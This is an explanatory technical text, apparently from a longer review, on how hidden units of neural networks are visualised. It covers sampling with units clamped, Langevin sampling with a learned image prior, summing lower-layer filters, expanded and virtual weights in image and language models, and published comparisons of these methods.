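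Fixing a hidden unit leaves every other unit in its layer free, whereas fixing the label "7" switches off the other nine labels, because only one can be on at a time. A hidden unit's samples are also harder to check, because we don't know in advance what they should look like, while anyone can tell whether an image sampled for the label "7" is a 7.

### What a set of samples adds

Samples from a unit are whole images that are plausible under the model, while activation maximization may produce only a fragment of an image. Erhan and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary. The viewer has to work out which feature the samples share, or which examples would fit the feature that activation maximization produces.

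An image's share of the samples depends on both how often the model generates it and how often it switches the unit on. Suppose that 7s make up 10% of the images the model generates and switch the unit on 60% of the time, while a certain smudge makes up 0.1% and switches it on 99% of the time. Among the samples, 7s will outnumber smudges by about 60 to 1, although the smudge excites the unit more. Samples therefore show what the unit usually responds to among the images the model generates, but they can easily miss the input that excites it most.

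The viewer still has to find the feature the samples share, as with dataset examples. Averaging the samples is a shortcut, because the parts that vary fade to grey and leave the shared feature sharp.

### When the mean resembles none of the samples

The mean of a unit's samples summarises them well if they are variations on one pattern. If half are 7s and half are 6s, the mean is a faint 7 on top of a faint 6, which the model would be unlikely to generate. The mean shows how often each pixel is on, but not which pixels are on together. A unit whose samples contain a stroke on the left or a stroke on the right, but never both, could have the same mean as a unit whose samples contain both strokes half the time and neither the other half.

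On MNIST digits, some of the 2009 sample means looked like two digits superimposed. On 20 × 20 pixel patches of natural images, Erhan and colleagues found that the sample distribution had many modes and that its mean was no longer interpretable. Grouping similar samples and averaging each group separately would help, but someone has to choose the number of groups.

### What the other units contribute

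One unit cannot produce the complete digits that a DBN generates, so the other free units supply the rest. The formula for step 2 shows how large their share can be. For example, a pixel with a bias of −2 is on 12% of the time when no hidden unit is active. If the chosen first-layer unit has a weight of +2 to this pixel, turning the unit on raises the probability to 50%. But if the other active units together contribute −3, the probability falls to 5%. A bright spot in the unit's filter may therefore be dark in most of its samples.

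Activation maximization produces pictures that look more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues think these may represent the unit itself more accurately than sampled patterns, which many other units help to produce. One way to reduce the other units' influence would be to subtract the mean of ordinary samples, drawn with no unit held on, from the unit's samples. This would remove what all the model's images have in common and leave what changes when the unit is on. The result would still include the effects of any other units that tend to be on at the same time.

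An image sampled with the unit on may not activate that unit strongly when passed back up through the network. The downward pass is random and may lose the relevant detail, and above the first layer the upward pass only approximates the generative model. Measuring the unit's activation on each sample would reveal such cases.

### When the chain gets stuck

Gibbs sampling produces states with the right frequencies only in the long run. A chain "mixes" well if its state soon stops depending on where it started and it moves freely among all the likely states. RBMs often mix badly, because each round updates one layer given the current state of the other, and the two layers can keep each other from changing. If the upper layer is in a state typical of a 7, it makes the lower layer produce a 7, which in turn restores the upper layer. If reaching a 6 required ten lower units to switch in the same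 round, each with a probability of 1%, the chance per round would be 10⁻²⁰.

Hinton and colleagues describe the digits as lying along "long ravines" in the energy landscape of the top two layers. A sampling chain can move along a ravine, producing one 7 after another in different handwriting, but it has difficulty crossing the ridge into another ravine. This probably makes hidden units harder to sample than labels, because a hidden unit may be on in several classes' ravines, while a fixed label requires the chain to explore only one.

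The samples from a chain don't reveal whether it has missed a mode. They may look varied but all come from one region, so a unit with two preferred patterns will seem to have only one. Running many chains from different starting points partly guards against this. Bengio suggests starting from the network's representation of a training example, which may reduce the number of rounds needed. But if the chain hardly moves, its samples will mostly reflect the starting example.

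Bengio also describes training in which one chain keeps running while the weights change. Each weight update makes the chain's current state less likely, which pushes the chain elsewhere and substantially improves mixing. Unit sampling cannot benefit from this because a trained network's weights stay fixed.

*Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012) proposes and experimentally tests the hypothesis that chains mix more easily at higher levels of representation. In pixel space, a chain moving from a 7 to a 6 has to pass through many images that are not digits. The path could be shorter in a higher layer, where units may stand for whole strokes. If so, the third layer of a DBN should be easier to sample than the first.

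### Using a separate image model

Clamped Gibbs sampling works only on networks that can generate images, which excludes stacked auto-encoders and ordinary classifiers. The way around this is to take the image model from somewhere else. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, combine a model of images, p(x), with the network under study, which supplies p(y | x). Here y is the event that the chosen unit is the most active in its group. By Bayes' rule,

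p(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x),

so a likely sample has to be a plausible image and also excite the unit. Either factor can be replaced without retraining the other, hence "plug and play".

To draw images from this distribution, the team adapted a method called Langevin sampling. It starts from some image and repeats the update

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y | x)/∂x + N(0, ε₃²),

where N(0, ε₃²) is random noise with standard deviation ε₃. The prior term, with multiplier ε₁, moves the image towards a more plausible image of any kind. The activation term, with multiplier ε₂, moves it towards one that excites the chosen unit more. The noise shakes the image so that it does not settle on a single peak.

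In the textbook version, both gradients have the same multiplier ε and the noise has variance 2ε. If p(x) is a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1, the gradient of log p(x) is −x. This gradient pulls values towards zero while the noise scatters them, and the two effects balance when the values have a variance of about 1, matching p(x). The full method also rejects some steps to correct for their size, but this requires computing p(x) itself. Nguyen and colleagues accept every step, which is nearly correct if the steps are small.

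For a hidden unit in a convolutional network, p(y | x) is a softmax over all the channels at the same position. This differs from the condition in a DBN, where any number of units can be on together. The gradient of the logarithm of the softmax output sᵢ is

∂log sᵢ/∂x = ∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ ∂aⱼ/∂x,

which raises the chosen activation and lowers its competitors in proportion to their share. The gradient of sᵢ itself is the same expression multiplied by sᵢ, so it almost vanishes when the unit is far from winning. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this, and not the competition between units, made earlier attempts to maximize softmax outputs go badly.

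### A prior made from a denoiser

The prior term needs only the gradient of log p(x), and a denoising auto-encoder can supply it. If R(x) is the denoised version of x, and the auto-encoder learned to remove Gaussian noise of small variance σ², then

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ².

The difference R(x) − x points from the image towards a more likely one nearby. For the bell curve, the best guess at the original value behind a noisy x is x/(1 + σ²), so the formula gives −x/(1 + σ²), which approaches the correct value of −x as σ shrinks. The denoising auto-encoder can therefore form part of a sampler, although it had no usable one in the 2009 comparison.

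Nguyen and colleagues first tried a denoiser for the pixels, but the images became blurrier and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. They then ran the update on the 4,096-number code of the image generator from their earlier work on activation maximization. With a separate seven-layer denoiser for these codes, the chain moved faster than in pixel space, but the images were much like those of the earlier method, which had only a simple Gaussian prior on the code.

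The team built a better denoiser from two parts they already had, the generator G, which turns a code into an image, and the network's lower layers, E, which turn an image back into a code. Together they form an auto-encoder for codes, R(h) = E(G(h)), where h now stands for the code. Passing a code through an image forces it to correspond to something the generator can draw. Even when trained without noise, the auto-encoder tolerated random disturbances of up to about 20% of the average code value. Adding noise to the code, the image and an intermediate layer during training made the chain move slightly faster, but training without noise gave better images. The team used the version without noise for their main results.

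### From sampling back to activation maximization

Setting ε₃ to zero turns the sampler into a search for a peak of p(x)p(y | x), which is activation maximization with an image prior. If p(x) is a Gaussian around the average image, the prior term simply shrinks every pixel slightly at each step, like the mildest of the penalties in common use. Setting ε₁ to zero as well leaves

x ← x + ε₂ ∂log p(y | x)/∂x,

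which is plain gradient ascent, and it produces the familiar noise-like images. (The target is the log-softmax probability instead of the raw activation, but either can serve in activation maximization.) Blurring, total variation and random shifts all play the part of a rough p(x). None of these methods adds noise during the search, so all their variety has to come from different starting images.

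The best version of the sampler is very close to the noiseless case. Its settings are ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷, and the noise is about a billion-billionth of the average code value. With small steps and a common multiplier ε, using too little noise is equivalent to raising the target probability to the power 2ε/ε₃², which exaggerates its peaks. For ε = 1 and this amount of noise, the power is 2 × 10³⁴. In theory, the chain should climb to the nearest peak and stay there.

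However, the chain does keep moving, and this seems to be due to the learned prior. In a test on the class "planetarium", the chain did not move between different images when the team removed the prior. With a small ε₁ it moved from one planetarium to another, and with a large ε₁ it drifted through images unrelated to the class. Adding noise often made the images worse without making the chain faster. The method is useful for finding varied images, but the theory of Langevin sampling does not justify reading their proportions as probabilities, whereas one could do so with a DBN chain that mixes well.

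### What these samples show about units

The gain in variety is easiest to see for class units. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the team's earlier activation-maximization method kept producing a close-up of one plant against a green background. The nine training photographs that activate the unit most look much the same. The new samples are closer to a random selection of cardoon photographs. This fits the difference between an extreme and a typical input. It also suggests that the earlier pictures lacked variety partly because the unit's strongest inputs are alike, and not just because the search failed to find others.

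Real photographs are still more varied than the samples, so patterns missing from the samples may also excite the unit. The average similarity between images of the same class was 0.23 for the samples and 0.10 for ImageNet photographs, where lower values mean more variety. A separate classifier recognised the intended class in 59.6% of the samples and 76.1% of the photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues also sampled two hidden units in the fifth convolutional layer of the classifier AlexNet, which earlier work had identified as detectors of faces and of text. For each unit they ran ten chains of 200 steps, discarded every image for which the unit's softmax probability was below 0.97, and displayed 400 of the rest, arranged by similarity. The face unit's samples included human faces from several angles, dog faces, masks, houses whose windows resemble eye sockets, and something like green hair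 above a flesh-coloured patch. This variety is a good reason to sample, since a single optimum would probably have shown only a face. However, the 0.97 cut-off removes weaker responses, so the display shows only inputs that excite the unit strongly.

The faces also come with hats, shirts of different colours and various backgrounds. In a DBN, the free units that fill in such details belong to the network under study, so the details reflect what that network has learned about its data. In this method, as in the team's earlier one, most of the details may come from the generator. The generator can draw things outside the ImageNet classes it was trained on, such as the alleys and hotel rooms it produced when the team connected it to a network for recognising places. But a shirt in a sample may have nothing to do with the face unit, and only changing the shirt and measuring the activation again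 would show whether it does.

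## How is a unit drawn by adding up the filters below it?

The linear combination method draws a unit from the trained weights alone. It needs no starting image, sampling or image generator, so nothing in the picture comes from outside the network. A second-layer unit has a weight vₖ to each first-layer unit k, whose filter is wₖ, and the picture is the weighted sum

u = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … = Σₖ vₖwₖ.

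A large positive weight adds a high-contrast copy of the filter to the picture, and a weight near zero adds almost nothing. A negative weight adds the filter with black and white swapped.

Lee and colleagues drew 200 second-layer units this way, using the 400 edge filters their first layer had learned from 14 × 14 patches of photographs. For each unit they printed a short row of images, with the sum on the left and the few most strongly weighted filters beside it. Most of the second-layer weights were very small, and only a few were strongly positive or negative. Some units combined edges along the same line into a longer contour, while others combined edges that meet at an angle into a corner or junction.

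The team had added a sparsity penalty to the usual DBN training. The penalty pushes the average probability that a unit is on towards a low target, 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second. A first-layer unit is therefore on for roughly one patch in fifty.

### A test with angled lines

The sum ignores the sigmoid between the two layers, so a corner in the sum does not prove that the unit responds to corners. Lee and colleagues also ran a test that includes the sigmoid, using stimuli from Ito and Komatsu's experiment on area V2, the second stage of the visual cortex, in macaque monkeys. Each stimulus is a pair of lines meeting at an angle. The team moved the stimuli around the patch to find where each unit responded most, centred them all there, and passed them through both layers.

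In the sparse network, 17% of the units responded most to an angle between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with the 22% that Ito and Komatsu had found in the monkeys. In a network trained without the sparsity penalty, the share was only 2%, even when its first layer had learned edge filters. Edge filters in the first layer are evidently not enough to produce corner detectors in the second.

Many units do prefer corners when the whole network is running, which supports the corner pictures as a group. But the percentage does not show that the units with corner pictures are the ones that prefer corners. The team showed this match for only a few units. It published full response profiles for four units, which it described as fairly typical, and each responded most when its strongest first-layer filters lined up with the stimulus. In a second test, with bars, angles, arcs, circles and three-armed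 stars, the team printed the three best stimuli for some units next to those units' filter sums.

The angle test also excluded units that responded most to random blurry patterns, and a unit's best angle may not be its best input overall. The agreement with the monkey data helps show whether the network is a good model of V2, but it isn't evidence that the pictures are accurate.

### Extending the sum to a third layer

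The same step works one layer up. If uⱼ is the picture of second-layer unit j, and tⱼ is its weight to a third-layer unit, the third-layer picture is Σⱼ tⱼuⱼ. Erhan and colleagues say that Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) drew their third layer this way in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, again keeping only the largest weights.

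The first layer of this convolutional network had 24 edge filters of 10 × 10 pixels. The team then trained a second layer of 40 units and a third layer of 24, using unlabelled photographs from a single category, such as faces, cars, elephants or chairs. The second-layer pictures resembled parts of the objects, and the third-layer pictures combined these parts into larger structures. Going by the layer sizes, a third-layer picture covers about 120 × 120 pixels, compared with 14 × 14 for the patches in the earlier work.

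Pooling adds an uncertainty that the 2008 pictures did not have. After the first layer, the network groups the copies of each edge detector into 3 × 3 blocks and passes on only whether any copy in the block is on. The edge may be at any of nine positions, but it has to be drawn at one of them or smeared over several. A sharp picture of a third-layer unit can therefore make the unit seem to need a more exact arrangement than it does.

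Lee and colleagues checked the third layer by measuring how well individual units distinguish faces, motorbikes and cars. The average area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, rose for faces from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. For cars it rose from 0.43 to 0.72 and 0.87. These scores are independent of the drawings because they come from the units' responses to photographs. They are consistent with drawings that look like faces, but a unit could also score well by responding to a hairline that hardly shows in its drawing.

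### Which filters to add

Erhan and colleagues object that no rule determines how many filters to include. Lee and colleagues drew some of their 2008 pictures from only the top three filters. Erhan and colleagues used 100 in their comparison, a number they chose by eye and describe as subjective.

They also warn that a picture made from a few strong connections ignores the rest of the layer. For example, suppose a second-layer unit has three weights of 1, to edges that form a corner, and 397 weights of −0.05. The top three filters give a picture of a corner. A corner in the input switches on those three first-layer units and adds 3 to the activation. If the same input also switches on 100 of the others, they subtract 5, so the unit's activation falls by 2, which the picture doesn't show.

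Including every filter would not necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose all the filters have length 1. If the 397 weak filters point in random directions, their weighted sum has a length of only about 0.05 × √397, or 1.0, compared with 1.7 for three unrelated strong filters. A picture drawn from all the filters would then show a corner with some noise over it. But if the weak filters were nearly identical, their sum could reach a length of almost 20 and hide the corner.

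Sparse weights reduce both problems. When a few weights stand out and the rest are close to zero, it is clear where to stop adding filters, and the discarded ones would have changed the picture little. Sparse activity also helps. With an average of 2% of the 400 first-layer units on, about eight are active at a time. If three of those detect the corner's edges, the other five subtract only 0.25 in the example.

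The second-layer weights were sparse partly because Lee and colleagues treated the layer's inputs as real numbers during training. When they used binary values instead, the weights became less sparse, although the other results hardly changed. In his thesis, *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Sparse Hierarchical Representations*, Lee (2010) writes that one benefit of the sparsity penalty is that filters are often easier to interpret. The convolutional networks needed the penalty even to learn oriented edges. Adding up filters may therefore work less well on networks trained without such a penalty.

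### What the sum leaves out

Even with every filter included, the sum ignores the sigmoid, and so treats each first-layer output as if it could rise or fall without limit. (When the first-layer units are far from saturation, the sum does point roughly along the gradient that activation maximization follows.)

The difference is clearest for an inhibitory connection. If a white bar inhibits the unit, the sum contains a black bar. A black bar turns the white-bar detector off, but in a sparse network that detector is almost always off already, so the unit's activation barely rises. The picture looks the same whether a black bar excites the unit or a white bar inhibits it. Printing the strongest filters separately, as Lee and colleagues did, helps if the viewer also knows the signs of their weights.

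Filters with excitatory connections to a unit can also cancel when added. Suppose a unit has equal positive weights to two edge detectors at the same place, one for light on the left and one for light on the right. Either edge excites the unit, but the two filters are negatives of each other, so their sum is plain grey.

The picture also leaves out the biases. A unit with weights of 1 to two line detectors and a bias of −0.5 has a positive activation when either line is present. With a bias of −1.5, its activation is positive only when both are present, but the picture is the same. Monkey neurons studied by Ito and Komatsu showed a similar contrast. Many responded to an angle roughly as the sum of their responses to its two lines, while 29 responded only to a narrow set of angles, which suggests a nonlinear computation.

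### Expanded weights in image networks

*Visualizing Weights* applies the same idea to InceptionV1, a much deeper network, under the name "expanded weights". To connect units several layers apart, the paper multiplies the weight matrices between them and either ignores the nonlinear steps or replaces each with the closest linear one. It usually stops at an earlier hidden layer instead of continuing to the pixels. This gives a small map for each pair of units, showing where in the image the earlier unit excites or inhibits the later one. Each map appears beside a picture of the earlier unit, made by activation maximization.

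Expanding the weights can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in the direct connections. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 responds to an area without colour at the centre of its receptive field. Its strongest inputs are a mixed group of units that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that these inputs share a pattern in which colour at the centre inhibits the unit.

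The approach has also been combined with activation maximization, by taking the weights at one position of a unit's field and searching for an image that maximizes the weighted sum of the lower units' activations there. For a car detector, the upper positions give pictures of windows and the lower ones give wheels. Unlike adding up fixed filters, this search takes into account the real nonlinearities below the unit. However, it gives only one image per position, so it misses cases where the unit responds to quite different things at the same place.

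Expanded weights can still cancel. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond where fine texture meets smooth texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. One set of inputs responds to fine texture on the left and another to fine texture on the right, and each is inhibited by the opposite arrangement. After multiplication, the effects of fine texture largely disappear from the map, even though the unit depends on it. One suggested remedy is to compute the gradient for particular images, which shows the two cases separately but requires choosing images.

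Researchers usually choose which connections to show by size, and admit they don't know how much the many small weights matter. They can instead compress the weights into a few components. Two components, one for fine texture and one for smooth, explain much of the wiring of a family of units. Compression reduces the need to discard individual connections, but a component may mix unrelated things, and it no longer corresponds to a unit with its own nonlinearity.

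### Layers that allow an exact reading

Another solution is to build the network so that its weights describe its computation exactly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers in which each hidden unit has two filters, f and g, and outputs the product (f·x)(g·x) instead of passing one sum through a sigmoid. An output that adds up such products, with weights pₖ, is

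y = Σₖ pₖ(fₖ·x)(gₖ·x) = xᵀQx,

where the matrix Q states how strongly each pair of input values acts together. One can make Q symmetric without changing y, and then split it into eigenvectors qᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ:

y = Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)².

Each qᵢ has as many entries as the input, so it can be displayed as an image. Together, these images and their eigenvalues reproduce the output exactly.

For a single hidden unit with a bar as f and a ring as g, of equal length and at right angles, the formula becomes

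(f·x)(g·x) = ¼[((f + g)·x)² − ((f − g)·x)²].

The first picture, f + g, is a bar with a ring, as in the linear combination method. The second, f − g, has a negative eigenvalue and is a bar with a ring of opposite contrast. If the input contains only the bar, the two terms cancel and the output is zero. The second picture therefore shows that the unit needs both parts, which a single sum cannot show.

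Pearce and colleagues trained such a network on MNIST digits. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but generally match features that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right. The eigenvalues also give a principled way to choose which eigenvectors to discard, because keeping those with the largest eigenvalues gives the best approximation to Q for that number of eigenvectors. The team found that keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy by only about 0.01%.

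They also tested the method where they knew the right answer, by training a network to output "true" if an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. The decomposition consistently gave one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target digit. Adding up filters could easily have failed here because a pattern and its negative cancel, but the square in the formula keeps both.

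This method deals most completely with the nonlinearity that adding up filters ignores, but it applies only to networks with bilinear layers, and the image networks in these experiments had only one. In deeper models, the researcher first has to find meaningful outputs to decompose. Pearce and colleagues obtained theirs by training sparse autoencoders on the model's activity, so the method again depends on data. Eigenvectors are also always at right angles to each other, but the features a network uses may not be.

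### Virtual weights in language models

Text has no pixels on which to draw a filter, so in language models the weighted connections themselves take the place of the picture. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace some of a model's nonlinear layers with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce those layers' outputs. Its features read from and add to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that all the layers share. If dₛ is everything that feature s adds to the stream before feature t reads it, and eₜ is the list of weights with which t reads, the virtual weight from s to t is

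Vₛₜ = dₛ·eₜ.

A reader can then understand t from the features with the largest weights to it, much as they can understand a second-layer unit from the strongest filters shown beside its sum.

The transcoder takes over the nonlinear step, so the direct effect of one feature on another's input is linear. But the weights then describe the replacement model, not the original. With the team's largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original in 50% of test cases. Virtual weights also leave out attention, which moves information between words.

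Choosing connections by size turns out to be unreliable here. Millions of features share the same stream, and two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For a feature that makes the model name a game, many of the largest weights led to features with no clear relation to games. The team therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together,

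Vₛₜ × E[aₛaₜ]/E[aₜ],

where a is a feature's activation and E is the average over a body of text. Many more of the top connections then made sense. But the adjustment can promote tiny weights merely because two features often occur together, and it handles inhibition badly, since a feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom active with it.

Restricting the features to a narrow task worked better. Most connections among features active on simple additions were interpretable. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" excite a feature for answers ending in 5.

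Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the problem in a one-layer model. The largest direct weight from the word fragment "IN" favours "utions" as the next fragment, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The model has about 2.9 million parameters but 331 million virtual weights, so training cannot set each virtual weight separately. Lee and colleagues' second-layer pictures are less prone to this problem because training directly adjusted each weight used to draw them. Their third-layer pictures and the expanded weights of InceptionV1 are more prone to it because both are computed by multiplying weights through an intermediate layer.

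Turner and colleagues ranked the virtual weights by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a training error of about 3.33. Choosing which weights to remove by size did far more damage. Ranking by effect gives a much better measure of what the discarded connections contribute, but it requires running the model on a great deal of text. It also leaves far too many connections to read, because roughly half of a random sample of the weights helped the model at least slightly on average.

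Another approach is to make the weights sparse during training, whereas the 2008 network penalised only activity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues force most of a language model's weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits they then isolate for simple tasks often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, joined by a few connections that are easy to interpret. However, the sparser models are less capable, and Turner and colleagues point to a replication in which such circuits, although small and readable, could misrepresent what the model computes.

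## What have comparisons on the same layer found?

Erhan and colleagues used all three methods to visualise the same second-layer units of a deep belief network, and the images of each unit often shared features. But the averaged samples from unit sampling nearly always looked like whole digits, while activation maximization gave sharper patterns that looked more like parts of images. The linear combinations showed only parts of those patterns. Comparisons from 2026 cover much larger networks and include newer methods related to activation maximization and unit sampling, but no linear combinations.

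### The networks of 2009

Lee and colleagues had drawn corner detectors by adding up filters, and the experiment was designed partly to check those drawings against the pictures other methods would give. The team trained a DBN and an SDAE on the deformed digits, and again on the 12 × 12 natural patches. The patches came from photographs whitened by Olshausen and Field, a step that evens out the strength of coarse and fine detail.

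For the digits, the team chose the learning rates, layer sizes and noise level that gave the lowest classification error after fine-tuning with labels, although they visualised the units before fine-tuning. The patches have no labels, so the team chose the settings with the lowest reconstruction error. RBMs can learn Gabor-like filters from natural patches, but in these experiments the RBMs with such filters never had the lowest reconstruction error. The DBN for patches therefore had poor-looking first-layer filters, which put the linear-combination method at a disadvantage because it adds those filters together.

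### Nine searches, one pattern

Erhan and colleagues' main finding, which they call very surprising, concerns activation maximization alone. Most of the nine random starts for a unit led to roughly the same pattern, and the highest activations they reached were close together. Since a third-layer unit could well have many peaks, the team concludes that either it was consistently lucky or units trained on such simple images tend to have a single dominant peak.

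The nine starting images are fairly similar to one another, however. Each pixel is a random number between 0 and 1. The square of such a number averages 1/3, and the product of two independent ones averages 1/4, so the cosine of the angle between two starting images is about (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. This makes the angle about 41 degrees, whereas two random directions in 784 dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. All nine images are light grey speckle, and a unit could have another peak that none of them leads to. But the search did reach different patterns on larger patches, so it could find several peaks in at least some cases.

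The patterns became more complicated in higher layers. Some third-layer units trained on digits produced what the team calls pseudo-digits. On natural patches, the DBN's second layer included units for gratings, while the SDAE's second and third layers included units for corners. The same method produced the images for both networks, so this is reasonable evidence that they had learned different features. The team also likens some units to complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge even if it shifts slightly. A single still image is weak evidence for this because it cannot show how a unit responds when the edge moves.

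### Does a pattern excite only its own unit?

As a further check, the team fed each unit's pattern back into the network and recorded how the other units responded. The entry in row i, column j of the resulting table is unit j's output, after the sigmoid, for the pattern found for unit i. They then normalized the columns, because some units respond to very many patterns.

Suppose there are 36 units and normalizing means dividing each column by its total. A unit that outputs 0.9 for every pattern then gets 0.03 everywhere. A unit that outputs 0.6 for its own pattern and 0.02 for each of the other 35 gets 0.46 on the diagonal and 0.015 elsewhere. In the real table, the strong values were on the diagonal, and Erhan and colleagues concluded that most patterns were specific to their own unit.

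Part of this result follows from the method. All the patterns have the same norm, and the pattern for unit j is the best image of that norm that the search could find for unit j. The diagonal entry should therefore be the largest in its column whatever the units have learned, unless the search failed. The size of the gap is more informative, because a small gap would have meant that many units prefer nearly the same input. The team reports this check only for activation maximization, although it could also have run sample means and filter sums through the same network.

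### Three pictures of each unit

The three-way comparison covers 36 second-layer units of the DBN trained on digits and 144 of the DBN trained on patches. Sampling represents each unit by the average of its samples. The team also showed individual samples for six units from each network. On patches, the samples from a unit were variations on a single pattern. On digits, each unit seemed to have one or two patterns, which is why some of the averages looked like two overlapping digits.

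| Method | Main setting | Result for the digit units |
|---|---|---|
| Unit sampling | One image every 100 Gibbs rounds, then the average | Almost always the shape of a digit, or of two superimposed |
| Linear combination | 100 filters, a number chosen by eye | Only parts of the patterns from activation maximization |
| Activation maximization | Best of nine random starts | Sharper patterns, more like parts of images |

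The comparison in the 2009 work supports the claim that many of the pictures share some features. This is weaker than the claim in the abstract, which describes the results as consistent across techniques. Nobody defined agreement between the three pictures or counted the units for which they agreed.

The team preferred activation maximization because its pictures looked sharper and more interesting. They judged this by eye, without a score or outside viewers, and had proposed two of the three methods themselves. A sharp picture can also misrepresent the unit. The contrast between whole digits and fragments is more reliable than the team's preference, since viewers can tell them apart without a score.

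The comparison also disadvantaged unit sampling and linear combinations. Averaging samples hides their variety, which is the main reason to sample, and with only six rows of samples per network, readers cannot see that variety for most units. Lee and colleagues had used linear combinations on a network trained with a sparsity penalty, where a few strong connections stood out. Erhan and colleagues list no such penalty among their settings, and they added up 100 filters per unit. Their finding that the sums show only parts of a pattern may not hold for sparse networks like the one Lee and colleagues used. It also leaves open whether Lee and colleagues' original pictures of corners were accurate.

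These results cover only one layer of one kind of network, because the team did not publish a three-way comparison for the DBN's third layer.

### The failure on larger patches

On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, neither activation maximization nor the average sample still gave a single meaningful picture of a unit. Erhan and colleagues suspect that the images had become too complex. A larger patch can hold several edges and textures in many arrangements, and a second-layer or third-layer unit may respond to quite different ones. The number of pixels alone cannot be the reason, because a digit has 784 pixels and a patch has only 400, but digits resemble each other much more than patches of photographs do. The team did not test this explanation, for instance by training on simple images of the same size.

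The failure mostly undermines the idea that one picture can represent a unit. Activation maximization still produced images and unit sampling still produced samples, so a researcher could have shown several of each. The team reports no linear combinations for these patches. That method always returns one picture, so it would not have revealed that anything had changed.

Erhan et al. (2009) doubted that simple pictures could still represent higher-layer units as images grew larger, but they expected convolutional networks to help. Later work on photographs supports both views, since it found units that respond to several distinct things but also produced recognisable pictures.

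### Using the pictures to compare networks

A year later, the group used activation maximization to compare networks instead of methods. Unsupervised pre-training, which produces a DBN by training layer by layer without labels, was known to improve classifiers. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues investigated the reason in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010). They trained a DBN with 2.5 million updates on unlabelled digits, fine-tuned it with 7.5 million updates on labelled ones, and visualised the same units before and after fine-tuning. They also visualised units in a network trained only on labelled digits.

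Fine-tuning barely changed the pictures. The first layer changed least and the third most, but each unit's pattern remained recognisable. After pre-training, the first layer seemed to detect strokes, the second parts of digits and the third whole digits. The network without pre-training also had localized filters in its first layer, but its second- and third-layer pictures were harder to interpret and bore little resemblance to those of the pre-trained network. The team took this to suggest that pre-training confines a network to a region of parameter space that training with labels alone would not reach.

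A unit whose picture is hard to interpret has not necessarily learned less. The search may have reached a noisy peak in one network and a smooth one in the other. The main conclusion also has support that does not rely on pictures of units. The team recorded the outputs of 50 networks with pre-training and 50 without on the whole test set, and mapped them to two dimensions. The two groups started in different regions and stayed there throughout training, which shows that they computed different functions.

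*Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* also concedes that one image per unit does not fully represent a nonlinear feature, because it does not show the set of inputs that strongly activate the unit. In 2009, the group had called the single dominant pattern a good characterization of a unit.

### Four methods on one layer of DINOv3

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares methods using numerical scores and raters who did not know which method had made a picture, both of which the 2009 comparison lacked. It studies one middle layer of DINOv3, a vision model that turns photographs into general-purpose representations, and describes that layer with the features of a transcoder trained on a million ImageNet photographs. A feature has an activation at each of 16 × 16 positions, and an image's score s(x) is 0.3 times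 the highest activation plus 0.7 times the average over all positions, with negative values counted as zero. An image therefore scores higher if it repeats the feature's pattern across the frame.

Dataset search, the simplest of the four methods, returns the four ImageNet photographs with the highest scores. The activation maximization method is MACO, which originally fixes the strength of every frequency in the image and searches only the phases. Zhou and colleagues, however, expand the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describe a direct search over pixels, with random transformations and no fixed frequency strengths. They also report high-frequency artifacts, which fixed strengths should have limited. Their baseline may therefore have been simpler and weaker than the original MACO.

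DiffExplainer looks for a text prompt instead of an image. It uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, and searches for

c* = arg max E[s(x)], with x drawn from p(x | c),

where c stands for the prompt. The prompt begins with "photo of" and continues with five "soft" tokens, lists of numbers that need not match any real word. The gradient runs from the feature's score back through the image generator to these numbers. The method can show only what some prompt evokes, and a feature for a particular curve or texture may have no such prompt. A related method that uses real words, DEXTER, reached a score of only 1.4 on one feature for which the others reached about 15, so it was not part of the main comparison.

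The fourth method, energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling (EnergyDPS), is the team's own. It is the closest of the four to unit sampling because it draws varied images from a distribution weighted towards images that activate the feature.

### How EnergyDPS draws an image

Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images. Zhou and colleagues look for a distribution q(x) that stays as close as possible to p(x) while raising the average score to a chosen level m. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)]. Adding the requirement on the average with a multiplier β and setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives log[q(x)/p(x)] = βs(x) + constant, so

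q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)).

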